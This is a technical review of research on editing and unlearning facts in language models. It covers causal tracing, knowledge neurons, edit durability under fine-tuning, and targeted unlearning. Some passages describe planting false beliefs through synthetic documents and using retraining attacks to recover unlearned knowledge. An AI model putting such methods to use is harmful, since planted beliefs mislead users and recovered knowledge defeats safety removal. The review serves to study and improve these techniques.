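Fact forcing matches the conditions of causal tracing most closely, because the model gets a noised subject and the edit has to restore the right answer. The team attribute the stronger link to the noise, since amplification has the same target with a normal prompt and shows a weaker link. A likely reason is that an edit under noise has to supply what the noise removed, just as restoring a clean state does in causal tracing. However, the link appeared only with fine-tuning, and the choice of layer alone explained 63.4% of the variance. Practical editing doesn't require correct answers about noised subjects, so the result is more useful for explaining the mismatch than for improving edits.

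Fact erasure is the problem closest to unlearning, and knowing where tracing located the fact didn't help with it. But "erasure" here means that the model gives the true answer a low probability. The fact could be suppressed rather than removed, and the experiment didn't test whether anything remained in the weights. It therefore leaves open whether tracing could help remove the stored information itself.

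### Good layers for editing belong to the model

Datta and colleagues provide better evidence that depth matters. They used R-ROME to edit every fact in five datasets at every layer of three models, then compared using the best layer for each fact with using a single layer, the best on average, for all of them.

Editing every fact at the single layer worked almost as well as choosing a layer for each fact. On one set of questions, rewrite accuracy in GPT-2 XL was 99.9% with the single layer and 100% with individually chosen layers. The largest gaps were on longer biographical texts, where the single layer reached 82.6% against 89.0% in GPT-2 XL, and 85.4% against 93.0% in Gemma 3 12B. The individually chosen layers also had an unfair advantage, because the researchers picked each fact's layer after seeing how every edit turned out.

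The best layers to edit varied in position from model to model but were much the same across datasets. A developer can therefore find a good layer by testing edits on a small sample of other facts. In GPT-2 XL, edits at randomly chosen layers carried over to reworded questions 59.2% of the time, compared with 81.5% at a layer chosen by the team's own method. The gap was smaller in Llama 2 7B, where the figures were 81.2% and 89.9%.

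Their method, Layer Gradient Analysis, doesn't look for the fact at all. For each layer L, it adds up the products

∇_L loss(old answer) · ∇_L loss(new answer)

over a sample of edits and picks the layer with the highest total. A high total means that training on the old answer and training on the new one would change that layer's weights in similar directions. In GPT-2 XL, this improved the overall editing score by an average of 1.9% over averaged causal tracing, which in turn did better than random choice. Tracing can therefore help to find a reasonable region for a whole model, even though it says little about which layer to use for a particular fact.

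How well the averages match also depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where edits still worked in layers far past those with large tracing effects. Two other localization methods agreed closely with tracing in both models, so a fault in the tracing method is unlikely to explain the mismatch in Dream.

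Choosing the layer to edit separately for each input has so far brought only small gains. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), edits to a model that handles images and text had a success rate of 96.0% with this method, compared with 95.2% with layers chosen by causal tracing. On reworded questions, the method lowered the success rate from 93.3% to 91.1%.

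### Why an edit can work somewhere else

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a fact stored in other layers. All layers add to the same running vector, so one layer can add enough of "Paris" to outweigh the "Seattle" that several others contribute. In a simplified model where the answer depends directly on this vector, x, an edit that adds Δ succeeds if

(u_Paris − u_Seattle) · (x + Δ) > 0

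where u_Paris and u_Seattle are the two answers' output embeddings. Only the total counts, and it makes no difference which layers produced the Seattle part of x. In a real transformer, later layers also react to what earlier ones add, which is why some depths work better than others.

This fits the conjecture of Meng and colleagues that any middle layer could store any fact. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. But they also note that arbitrarily rearranging a transformer's layers does serious damage, so it should matter where information enters the vector. They leave the explanation as a hypothesis.

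If this is right, a successful edit may leave much of the old fact in place. ROME changes one matrix in one layer, so whatever other layers store about Seattle stays in their weights. The edited model would resemble one that had learned to suppress a phone number, though nobody trained it to hide anything. This doesn't settle whether such an edit survives later fine-tuning.

#### Edits can open unused pathways

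Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how an MLP can change an answer that it normally has no part in choosing. They started with activation patching, which copies part of the network's internal state from one prompt into another. Suppose h holds an MLP's activations for a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and h′ its activations for one about the Colosseum. Patching along a single direction v gives

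h_patched = h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

Now let v = (d + q)/√2, where d and q are perpendicular directions of length 1. Direction d distinguishes the two prompts, but Wd = 0, so it has no effect on the MLP's output. Direction q could push the model's answer towards Rome, but it has the same activation in both prompts, so it normally doesn't help to choose between the cities. Patching along v changes the MLP's output by

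½ (d·h′ − d·h) Wq

The difference between the prompts comes from d, and the effect on the answer comes from q. The patch connects two directions that are unrelated in the model's normal computation. There are many directions like d because an MLP has more activations than outputs. In one small GPT-2 model, 3,072 activations feed into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on the outputs.

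In GPT-2 XL, the team found directions of this kind that changed the model's answers to factual prompts. Copying the whole set of activations from the same MLP had a negligible effect, so the layer wasn't normally supplying the answer. A slightly more general kind of patching closely imitates ROME edits in layers 20 to 35. When the team removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. ROME could therefore work in almost any MLP between the layers that retrieve a fact and those that use it, whether or not that MLP stores the fact. This isn't a problem for someone who only wants a different answer, but it means that a successful edit doesn't prove where the fact was stored.

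Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached the same conclusion for a behaviour, truthfulness, in a model with seven billion weights. Earlier work had used probes to select 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. Adding a simple vector to those heads made answers more truthful, while doing the same to random heads often had no effect, which suggested that the 16 heads were special. Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Random sets often did as well as the selected one, and both came close to the results of fine-tuning all the heads, so the earlier difference had mostly reflected how well a crude edit suited particular heads. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, five were each enough on their own, and the probes had not singled out any of those five.

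### What tracing measures

Another reply to Hase and colleagues' result is that tracing measures which internal states carry information about the answer while the model processes a prompt, whereas editing depends on what happens when someone changes the weights. Hase and colleagues accept this and still regard tracing as useful evidence about how the model recalls facts. ROME also works better on average at the last token of the subject's name, which tracing had singled out. Hase and colleagues' result counts against using tracing to choose which layer to edit for a particular fact, but it doesn't show that tracing is wrong about which states carry the information.

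Tracing may also be too unstable to give each fact a single layer. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing put the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16, 12 or 20, and the Space Needle's at layer 18 or 14, depending on the wording of the prompt. These are only two examples, but a measure that moves by several layers when the wording changes can't correlate strongly with anything specific to the fact.

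Other localization methods might do better, so a poor result for tracing doesn't settle whether location matters. Guo and colleagues, for instance, use probes to find lookup layers, though their goal is unlearning. But Hase and colleagues' zeroing experiment and the agreement among three methods in Dream suggest that changing the method won't by itself make a fact's apparent location a good guide to where to edit it.

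### The dispute over knowledge neurons

Some researchers have tried to locate facts much more precisely than by layer. In 2022, Dai and colleagues proposed that a fact such as "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" depends on two to five "knowledge neurons", individual MLP units that each have one key and one value vector. They found these units by scaling a unit's activation from zero up to its normal value w̄ and adding up how strongly the probability P of the right answer responds along the way:

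score = w̄ ∫₀¹ (∂P/∂w at w = γw̄) dγ

Setting the highest-scoring units to zero lowered the probability of the right answer and left other answers mostly unaffected.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. In BERT, they found one unit for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". These units were as localized as the units for facts and were in the same upper layers. Switching off the plural unit also made "scattered" less likely, although that word doesn't require a plural noun ("scattered rioting" is grammatical). The unit seemed to reflect which words often occur together rather than a grammatical rule.

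The units also had little effect on the final answer. Switching them off reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's grammatical choices. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite success rates between 1.7% and 47.9% for edits to knowledge neurons. Such edits also usually failed in GPT-2 XL, where Meng and colleagues found that they made the new answer more probable than the true one in 28.7% of cases, up from 22.2% before editing.

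ROME changes answers much more reliably, but Niu and colleagues doubt that it changes knowledge. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. The researchers conclude that MLPs store patterns of word use rather than facts.

The examples also support a weaker conclusion. Meng and colleagues had already noted that ROME's edits work in one direction, and that a model stores "The Space Needle is in Seattle" separately from the same fact stated the other way round. If so, a precise edit should change one and not the other. The toothache example is harder to explain this way, because the two prompts differ only in a synonym. It suggests that the edit's key was tied to a particular word, or that the model reaches the same fact through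 different weights for different wordings.

Niu and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues about the limits of tracing but reject the idea that understanding a model's mechanisms may not help to change it. They think editors have looked at too small a part of the mechanism and should consider attention and whole circuits as well as MLPs. So far, they have proposed this as a direction for research and have not produced an editing method that works better.

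### Are individual facts localized at all?

Recent work has found both very compact and very scattered mechanisms for recalling facts. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, make the best case for compact ones. They looked for MLP units that respond strongly and consistently to one person or place, whatever the prompt asks about that subject. For 99% of 200 well-known subjects in Qwen2.5-7B, the top-ranked unit was in layers 0 to 5.

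When the team multiplied the activation of Barack Obama's unit, in layer 2, by −3, the model's recall score for facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. They found a comparable effect for 131 of the 200 subjects. They then replaced the subject's name in each question with "X", gave X an average subject's internal vector, and activated that subject's units. The right answer was among the model's top five predictions for 63.3% of the 109 questions it could answer with the real name, compared with 1.8% when they activated another subject's unit or none. For most of the subjects where this worked, one unit was enough.

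These effects were weaker in the other six models, and multiplying by −3 is more drastic than switching a unit off. The results also concern a person rather than a single fact. One value vector in layer 2 probably doesn't contain Obama's wife, birthplace and party in a form the output can use. Yona and colleagues describe the units as access points that later layers may need to retrieve anything about him. Disabling such a unit could block access to many facts at once while leaving them all in the weights.

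In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for minimal sets of layers for processing a subject's name, meaning sets from which no layer can be removed without losing the answer. In their example, "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first found that Merkel's vector needed no further processing after layer 9. They then tried skipping some of the earlier layers. They fed her name's embedding directly into layer 4 and passed the result to layer 8, while the skipped layers received activations for Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" and not "English", the skipped layers weren't necessary.

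Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and most had at least one alternative set of layers that also produced the answer. The alternatives were usually deeper and longer. The experiment makes the model run in unusual ways, so an alternative that works under these conditions may play little part in normal recall. It could still matter for removal, because damaging the main set of layers may leave another intact.

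Hochman and colleagues suggest that this explains why edits work in unexpected places. If recall takes several steps, an edit can succeed by changing any necessary step, even if the fact's content enters at a different one. Multi-step recall could also reconcile their results with those of Yona and colleagues. A single early unit may identify Obama, while the facts about him depend on many weights in later layers.

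Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, found that facts a model learns on one task often fail to appear on others at the same point in training. The weights they identified as responsible for the same fact also differed between tasks. They found that step-by-step reasoning helps partly because it brings in weights tied to other tasks. If a developer edits or removes a fact using only one kind of question, a model that reasons before it answers may still reach the old fact through weights the edit didn't change.

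## Whether edited facts survive later fine-tuning

Researchers know which weights an editing method changed, whereas they have to infer where a network stores a pretrained fact. They can therefore fine-tune the changed weights, or all the others, and check whether the edit survives.

Suppose an editor has changed an MLP's second matrix to W′, so that the activations k\* for a subject now produce the output v\*, as in ROME. Later fine-tuning changes the matrix by ΔW and the activations by Δk. For the same subject, the output becomes

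(W′ + ΔW)(k\* + Δk) = v\* + ΔW k\* + (W′ + ΔW) Δk

The term ΔW k\* comes from training the edited matrix, and the last term comes from training earlier layers. As with any frozen layer, changes in earlier or later layers can make an edit fail even if the edited weights stay the same.

### How many edits fine-tuning removes

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited GPT-J, GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with three methods. MEMIT spreads its changes over several layers. AlphaEdit does too, but only in directions that the model's existing facts hardly use. MEND trains an auxiliary network to convert an ordinary fine-tuning gradient into an edit. The team inserted between 100 and 10,000 facts, then fine-tuned the models, mostly on common-sense questions, using LoRA, a variant called DoRA, or training of all the weights. The table gives the percentage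 of successful edits for 10,000 facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset. An edit succeeds if the new answer is the model's top prediction.

| Model | Editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 96.6 | 66.5 | 89.4 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 89.8 | 50.0 | 74.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 62.6 | 20.3 | 63.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 62.3 | 25.8 | 22.1 |
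| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 48.6 | 48.6 | 14.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | AlphaEdit | 84.3 | 46.0 | 24.4 |

Across these three models and all numbers of edits, full fine-tuning lowered the zsRE success rate by an average of 38%, and LoRA and DoRA lowered it by just under 30%. The results varied widely by model and editing method. Full fine-tuning lowered the success rate by 4.5% in GPT-J and by 74% in Llama 2. In GPT-2 XL, it left MEMIT's edits intact and removed most of AlphaEdit's.

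Cheng and colleagues also measured the share of individual edits that stopped working. The highest was 25.3%, for GPT-J with 10,000 AlphaEdit edits and LoRA fine-tuning. This doesn't fit the table, where success in the same setting fell from 89.8% to 50.0%, which requires at least 44% of the successful edits to fail. Either the two measures define success differently or one of them is wrong.

The losses were usually smaller on CounterFact, another set of facts, where an edit succeeds if the new answer is more probable than the old one. With 10,000 MEMIT edits in GPT-J, LoRA lowered success by about 5 points on CounterFact and 30 on zsRE. The different facts could explain some of this gap, but many of the lost zsRE edits may still have influenced the model when they no longer determined its answer.

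### Tuning only the edited or only the unedited layers

For Llama 2 with AlphaEdit and CounterFact, the team also fine-tuned either only the layers that AlphaEdit had changed or only the other layers. They expected tuning the changed layers to remove the edits and tuning the others to preserve them. The last column gives the average score on the new tasks, and the other figures are percentages of successful edits.

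| Layers tuned | 100 edits | 100 edits, reworded prompts | 1,000 edits | 1,000 edits, reworded prompts | New tasks (1,000 edits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 95.8 | 4.8 |
| Edited only | 66.0 | 68.0 | 57.8 | 61.0 | 65.4 |
| Unedited only | 72.0 | 64.0 | 60.3 | 54.4 | 72.5 |
| All, as reported | 98.0 | 93.0 | 90.6 | 77.0 | 81.0 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that tuning either part alone removes more edits than tuning all layers. They suggest that when fewer layers can change, each has to change more. But the success rates they report for tuning all layers, 98.00% and 90.55%, are identical to the paper's figures for GPT-2 XL tuned with DoRA. The paper's main results for Llama 2, with the same editing method and dataset, are 48% to 66% with 100 edits and 49% to 57% with 1,000. If the Llama 2 figures are the right ones, tuning all layers removed at least as many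 edits as tuning either part.

The comparison between the two parts doesn't depend on that row. Tuning only the edited layers removed many edits, even though the model learned the new tasks less well than when the team tuned the other layers. One would expect this if the edits were in those layers and training overwrote them.

Fine-tuning only the unedited layers also stopped many edits from working, and more failed on reworded prompts. This training did not change the weights that AlphaEdit had edited, so restoring the other layers' earlier weights would recover the edited model exactly. Fine-tuning had therefore suppressed the lost edits rather than erased them. Protecting the edited layers was not enough to keep the edits working.

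### Edited facts compared with pretrained facts

Fine-tuning might cause similar losses in any fact, edited or not. To test this, Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared 50 edited facts with 100 unedited facts that the same model had learned in pretraining. Before editing, the model gave the right answer for each fact a probability at least 0.1 higher than any other answer. The researchers removed fine-tuning texts that shared keywords with the test facts, and stopped training each model at the same level of performance on the new data.

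The table gives the percentage of facts for which Llama 3 8B still gave the intended answer after fine-tuning on instructions. MALMEN, like MEND, uses an auxiliary network to calculate its edits.

| Editing method | Edited layers | Edited facts | Pretrained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 6 | 37.4 | 82.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 1 | 63.4 | 83.1 |
| MALMEN | 27–32 | 81.5 | 81.7 |

MALMEN's edits seem to last as well as pretrained facts, but the losses came at different stages. The model's accuracy on pretrained facts fell from 100% to about 80% during editing, then hardly changed during fine-tuning. All the edits worked at first, but almost a fifth of MALMEN's failed during fine-tuning.

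MALMEN's edits outlasted ROME's, which were made in earlier layers. This is the opposite of what we would expect if early layers protected content, but the methods differ in much more than depth, so it isn't evidence that late layers are safer. Wen and Zhang made ROME and single-layer fine-tuning edits at different early layers of GPT-2 XL, and the choice of layer made little difference to how well the edits survived.

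Survival also depended on the later data. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL separately on web text, film reviews to classify, instructions, and short factual statements in the same format as the edits. Among the single-fact methods, ROME's edits survived worst after training on the first three and best after training on the factual statements. MALMEN's edits lasted about as well as pretrained facts on the first three but less well on the factual statements. No method's edits were as durable as pretrained facts on all four.

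#### What replaces a lost edit

When fine-tuning removes an edit, the model often doesn't return to its old answer. Wen and Zhang used ROME to make GPT-2 XL name Apple, instead of Microsoft, as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. Apple's probability fell from 0.992 after the edit to 0.297 after 0.4 epochs of fine-tuning on web text. After two epochs, the top three answers were Intel, Nokia and Google. Cheng and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model whose answer had been edited from "Paris" to "Philadelphia" answered "London" after fine-tuning.

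Wen and Zhang take this as a sign that ROME erases old facts well. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) gives strong evidence against that. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues searched for a single set of weights in ROME's edited matrix that would bring back old answers when set to zero. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing 10% of the matrix made the old answer more probable than the new one for 82% of edits not used in the search. For 77%, the model's top prediction matched that of the unedited model. Since the search never used these facts, their old answers must have come from the remaining weights. Fine-tuning can evidently weaken an edit without restoring the answer the edit suppressed.

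Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits succeed because of attention in later layers. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution to the new answer's score was 35 times the usual size, and later attention layers amplified it. Fine-tuning those layers could plausibly disrupt an edit without changing the edited matrix. This would help explain Cheng and colleagues' result with unedited layers, although neither team tested the connection.

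### Freezing the layers around an edit

Wen and Zhang put edits in layer 1 of the 48-layer GPT-2 XL and then fine-tuned only the layers above 10, 20, 30 or 40. The more layers they froze, the more edits survived. When they trained only the layers above 40, edited facts lasted as well as pretrained ones. They froze the edited layer and everything before it in all four versions, so changes in later layers must have caused the losses at the lower thresholds.

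In another experiment, the researchers made the edits in layer 10, then fine-tuned only five consecutive layers at a time. The fewest edits survived when those five layers were centred on layer 10, and more survived when the layers were farther away. Pretrained facts survived about equally well whichever five layers were trained. This is the clearest evidence that an edit's location affects its durability, though it comes from one model and 50 edited facts.

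Here too, models with more frozen layers needed more epochs to reach the same performance on the new data. Wen and Zhang add that the method cannot work once edits occupy all the layers. Cheng and colleagues froze only the edited layers, leaving the layers just before and after them free to change.

### Why pretrained facts last longer

Wen and Zhang suggest that pretrained facts last because they appear in many wordings during pretraining and the model stores them across many layers, whereas an edit usually comes from one wording and changes few layers. They did not test these explanations separately, but other studies have tested parts of them.

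#### Number and variety of exposures

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tested the effect of wording by resuming the pretraining of OLMo models and inserting passages about invented people and places ten times, 100 steps apart, as either identical copies or paraphrases. Identical copies raised the probability of the facts more at first, but the model forgot them faster. By step 2,000, about 1,000 steps after the last insertion, the probabilities were similar for both groups. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) cites a similar finding from Wen and Zhang that edits survived later fine-tuning better if the editing had used paraphrases.

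In a controlled test, *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) varied how much of the data for a later training stage the model had seen in pretraining, and found that more early exposure made the content more robust. The paper also measured how much a 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model forgot about 50,000 instruction examples after fine-tuning on chemistry. The model forgot least about the examples that its pretrained version had already predicted well. Most of the instruction examples are not single facts, so the result may not carry over to edits.

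For individual facts, the evidence on frequency is mixed. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found that how often a name appeared in pretraining was the strongest predictor of whether a model learned or retained updated facts about it. But even facts about common names improved briefly and then declined. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed 43 identifiers, from a catalogue of gene functions, that a model already knew. The model lost 24 of them during fine-tuning, and neither their frequency in the literature nor how well the model had known them significantly predicted which ones it lost. With only 43 identifiers, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

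High initial confidence doesn't protect an edit either. After editing with ROME, the model assigned the new answers an average probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for the pretrained facts that outlasted them. The size of an edit's effect on the model's activations may matter, though. Cheng and colleagues compared 20 prompts from surviving edits with 20 from failed ones and found that the surviving edits had changed the activations more.

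#### Redundancy across layers

In Wen and Zhang's GPT-2 XL experiments, MEMIT's edits survived fine-tuning less well than ROME's, although MEMIT changed layers 3 to 8 and ROME changed only layer 6. This isn't a fair test of whether spreading a fact over more layers protects it, because MEMIT inserted ten facts at once and ROME inserted one. Wen and Zhang attribute MEMIT's worse result to its larger total change to the model.

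Facts learned by ordinary fine-tuning can also disappear, so fragility isn't limited to localized edits. In *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on 2,000 unfamiliar facts from the quiz dataset TriviaQA until it knew them all. It still answered an average of 39.8% correctly after further training on other sets of facts, and 57.9% after further training on chat, code or maths data.

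Mixing random word sequences into the first stage and general text into the second raised the 39.8% to 88.9%. Chen and colleagues propose that this helps partly because the model stores the facts in earlier and more varied layers. To test this, they converted each layer's vector into word predictions and noted where the right answer first appeared. For TriviaQA, the average layer of first appearance moved from 24.2 to 22.6, and the standard deviation rose from 4.7 to 5.0. These shifts are small, and the method detects the layer where an answer becomes readable, which may come well after the layers that store it. The mixing also changed the second stage of training, so the shift in layers may not be what preserved the facts.

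#### Format and overlap with the new data

Wen and Zhang think ROME's edits survived fine-tuning on factual statements best because those statements had the same format as the edits. They did not vary the format while keeping the facts the same, so this remains a guess. It also can't be a general rule, because fine-tuning on the same data damaged MALMEN's edits the most. Chen and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning on other facts caused more forgetting than fine-tuning on chat, code or maths.

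Whether an edit survives may depend more on whether later updates change the same weights than on the edit's format, but most of the evidence comes from later edits rather than later fine-tuning. *MEMOIR* (2025) writes each edit into a different subset of weights. After 1,000 edits to a Llama 3 model, accuracy on the first 100 was near 90%, compared with 71% for AlphaEdit.

An edit that survives many later edits can still be easy to lose. In *ForgetBench* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), AlphaEdit retained 97.9% of earlier edits in a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1 model as the total rose to 500, but accuracy was 93 points lower on reworded questions. Cheng and colleagues found in many of their experiments that fine-tuning removed more of AlphaEdit's edits than of MEMIT's. They suggest that fine-tuning can freely overwrite the directions AlphaEdit uses because existing facts don't depend on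 them. But plain gradient descent would change those directions only if the new data activated them. Adam might change them anyway, but nobody has shown that it does.

#### Training on many documents

A developer can also insert a fact by fine-tuning the model on many texts that present it as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this method with AlphaEdit in Llama 3.3 70B, using 40,000 synthetic documents for each false fact, such as the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. The model trained on these documents used the false facts in related tasks and usually defended them when another model argued against them. Facts inserted with AlphaEdit generally failed such tests. Varied documents also worked better than paraphrases of a single description. The tests didn't change the model's weights, so they don't show whether the facts would survive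 further fine-tuning.

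## Unlearning aimed at particular layers or components

Unlike editing, which is meant to produce a new answer, unlearning is meant to remove the old one from the model's weights as well as its replies. A developer can confine most unlearning methods to chosen layers or components by freezing the rest, and several teams have tested whether this choice affects how thoroughly the content is removed.

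### Lowering the probability of the forget set

Gradient ascent, the simplest method, reverses ordinary training. Let p be the probability of an answer in the forget set, and s the answer's score before the model turns scores into probabilities. Ordinary training raises log p, and gradient ascent lowers it. Since

∂ log p / ∂s = 1 − p

the push against the answer grows stronger as the answer disappears. Nothing in the method makes it stop, so it goes on to damage other abilities. Guo and colleagues use a loss based on log(1 − p) instead. The derivative of −log(1 − p) is p, so the push fades once the answer has become unlikely. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), a common choice in recent work, also has a bounded objective and is generally more stable than gradient ascent, as Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, explain.

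Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) show in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* that gradient ascent is hard to control. They taught Llama 3.1 8B a set of exam questions on chemistry, history and law in seven languages, then tried to remove the chemistry by gradient ascent on all layers, using three of the languages. Average chemistry accuracy fell from 75% to 1%, but accuracy on history and law also fell, from 59% to 20%. With a learning rate a fifth as high, the model retained history and law, but chemistry accuracy was still 56%. These runs had no retain set, whereas most methods add a retain term to the loss to limit this kind of damage.

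### RMU

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) targets the model's internal vectors rather than its answers. Let h_l(x) be the running vector after layer l for a text x, and h_l⁰(x) the same vector in the original model. RMU minimises

‖h_l(x_forget) − u‖² + α ‖h_l(x_retain) − h_l⁰(x_retain)‖²

where u is a random vector, chosen once and scaled to a typical length. The first term drives texts from the forget set towards u, and the second keeps texts from the retain set where they were. According to Li and colleagues, the original version changes three consecutive layers, which its developers picked by trial and error.

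This loss doesn't include the correct answers, and layer l doesn't have to store them. RMU can work by giving the later layers an input they can't use, while leaving their weights unchanged. All texts in the forget set also have the same target, u, so one shared change may account for much of the effect, and undoing it could restore many facts at once.

RMU is easy to reverse. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, used it on a model trained on the Harry Potter books. They scored how closely the model's continuations matched the original text, with 100 as a perfect match. RMU lowered the score from 99.7 to 0.4, and 50 steps of retraining on 100 samples, a quarter of the forget set, raised it to 91.9. With a version of RMU that adds adversarial training for robustness, retraining raised the score from 1.0 to 93.9. They scored the whole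 forget set, so part of the recovery may come from passages the model had just seen again.

### Four facts and one shared readout

A model small enough to solve by hand shows why it can matter whether unlearning changes lookup or readout. This is an invented illustration. The model stores four facts, each a number it should output, and all four numbers are 1. Its output for fact i is

y_i = b a_i

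where a_i is a lookup weight that belongs to one fact and b is a readout weight that all four share. After training, b and all the a_i equal 1.

Suppose someone unlearns all four facts, and an attacker then retrains the model on facts 1 and 2. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors on those two facts. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights change by

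da_i/dt = −b (b a_i − 1), db/dt = −Σ a_i (b a_i − 1)

where i is 1 or 2 and the sum covers the same two facts. The weights a_3 and a_4 don't affect the loss, so they stay put. Multiplying the first equation by a_i and summing gives the same result as multiplying the second by b. It follows that

b² − Σ a_i²

never changes during retraining.

Now suppose the unlearning method had set the readout b to 0 and left the lookup weights at 1. All four outputs are 0, so the facts appear to be gone. The conserved quantity, counting only facts 1 and 2, is 0 − 2 = −2. Retraining ends when b a_1 and b a_2 are both 1, so each of these lookup weights is then 1/b, and

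b² − 2/b² = −2

This gives b² = √3 − 1, or b ≈ 0.86. Facts 3 and 4 therefore return to 0.86 without being retrained. Even if the attacker has only one of the four facts, the other three return to about 0.79.

If the method had instead set the four lookup weights to 0 and left b at 1, the conserved quantity would be 1. Retraining would end with b ≈ 1.41 and a_1 = a_2 ≈ 0.71. Facts 3 and 4 would stay at b × 0 = 0 however strong the readout became.

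The outputs that return in the first case carry old information. If fact 3 had been 2 rather than 1, retraining would have brought it back as 1.71. In the second case, nothing in the final weights depends on what fact 3 used to be.

The example is heavily simplified. Setting a shared readout to 0 would also block the output of every fact the developer wants to keep, so a real method has to find a change that affects mainly the forget set. The algebra also doesn't favour early layers as such, because the product b a_i is the same in either order. If the shared weight came first and each fact had its own weight near the output, the early weight would be the worse target. Lookup is the better target only if facts share less of it than of the readout.

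### Targeting lookup in language models

Guo and colleagues tested the difference in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. The accuracy of their probes for athletes' sports rose steeply in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma 7B and layers 2 to 8 of the other two models, so they treated the MLPs in those layers as the lookup mechanism. Some attention heads after layer 2 also affected the information about the sport, but the team left these heads out because they may have other roles.

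Probes need a short list of possible answers, which CounterFact doesn't have, so the team used path patching there. This method corrupts the signal from one component to another and measures how the gap between the scores of a right and a wrong answer changes. The team first found the components with a large direct effect on the output and treated them as the readout. They then patched the paths from each MLP to those components and classified the MLP as lookup if this changed the gap by more than 0.02.

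They compared lookup targeting with two methods that rank components by their effect on the output: causal tracing and a faster approximation of it, attribution patching. In Gemma 7B, both methods picked mainly later MLPs. As baselines, they trained all weights, all MLPs, randomly chosen components or randomly chosen MLPs. They matched the number of trainable weights between the localized and random sets.

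In one experiment, researchers tried to make the models forget which sport every basketball player plays. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The multiple-choice questions had four options, so guessing gives 25%.

| Weights trained | Basketball players, usual prompt | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
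| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| All weights | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

Unlearning aimed at the components picked by attribution patching removed the answer completely under the usual prompt, but the model still chose it in three quarters of the multiple-choice questions. Lookup targeting and training every weight both did much better, so most of the benefit came from avoiding the components that tracing picks. Lookup targeting lowered MMLU scores slightly less than training every weight did.

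#### Retraining on half of the facts

Guo and colleagues used a version of Deeb and Roger's relearning test to check whether the facts were still in the weights. They retrained the model on the true answers for half of the edited facts, then scored it on the other half. They retrained for 20 iterations, using a large LoRA update on all of the model's linear layers.

The retraining test used models that had been edited to give 16 or 64 athletes a false sport, chosen at random from the two wrong options among football, baseball and basketball. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

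This was the only task on which the test distinguished the methods. In another task, the team had edited the model to answer "golf" for every player of one sport, and retraining recovered 100% of the original answers under every method. A model that relearns basketball for half of the players can infer it for the rest, so full recovery doesn't show that the facts had survived under any method. On CounterFact, retraining recovered at most 7% of the answers under any method, including those that had trained all weights. Even on the task that distinguished the methods, each run had only 8 or 32 test facts.

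The paper's appendix also weakens the case for lookup targeting. Lookup remained the best choice in the relearning test, but the appendix describes all four baselines, including random MLPs, as competitive with it. The experiment is therefore good evidence against choosing weights by causal tracing, but much weaker evidence that a developer needs to find the lookup layers.

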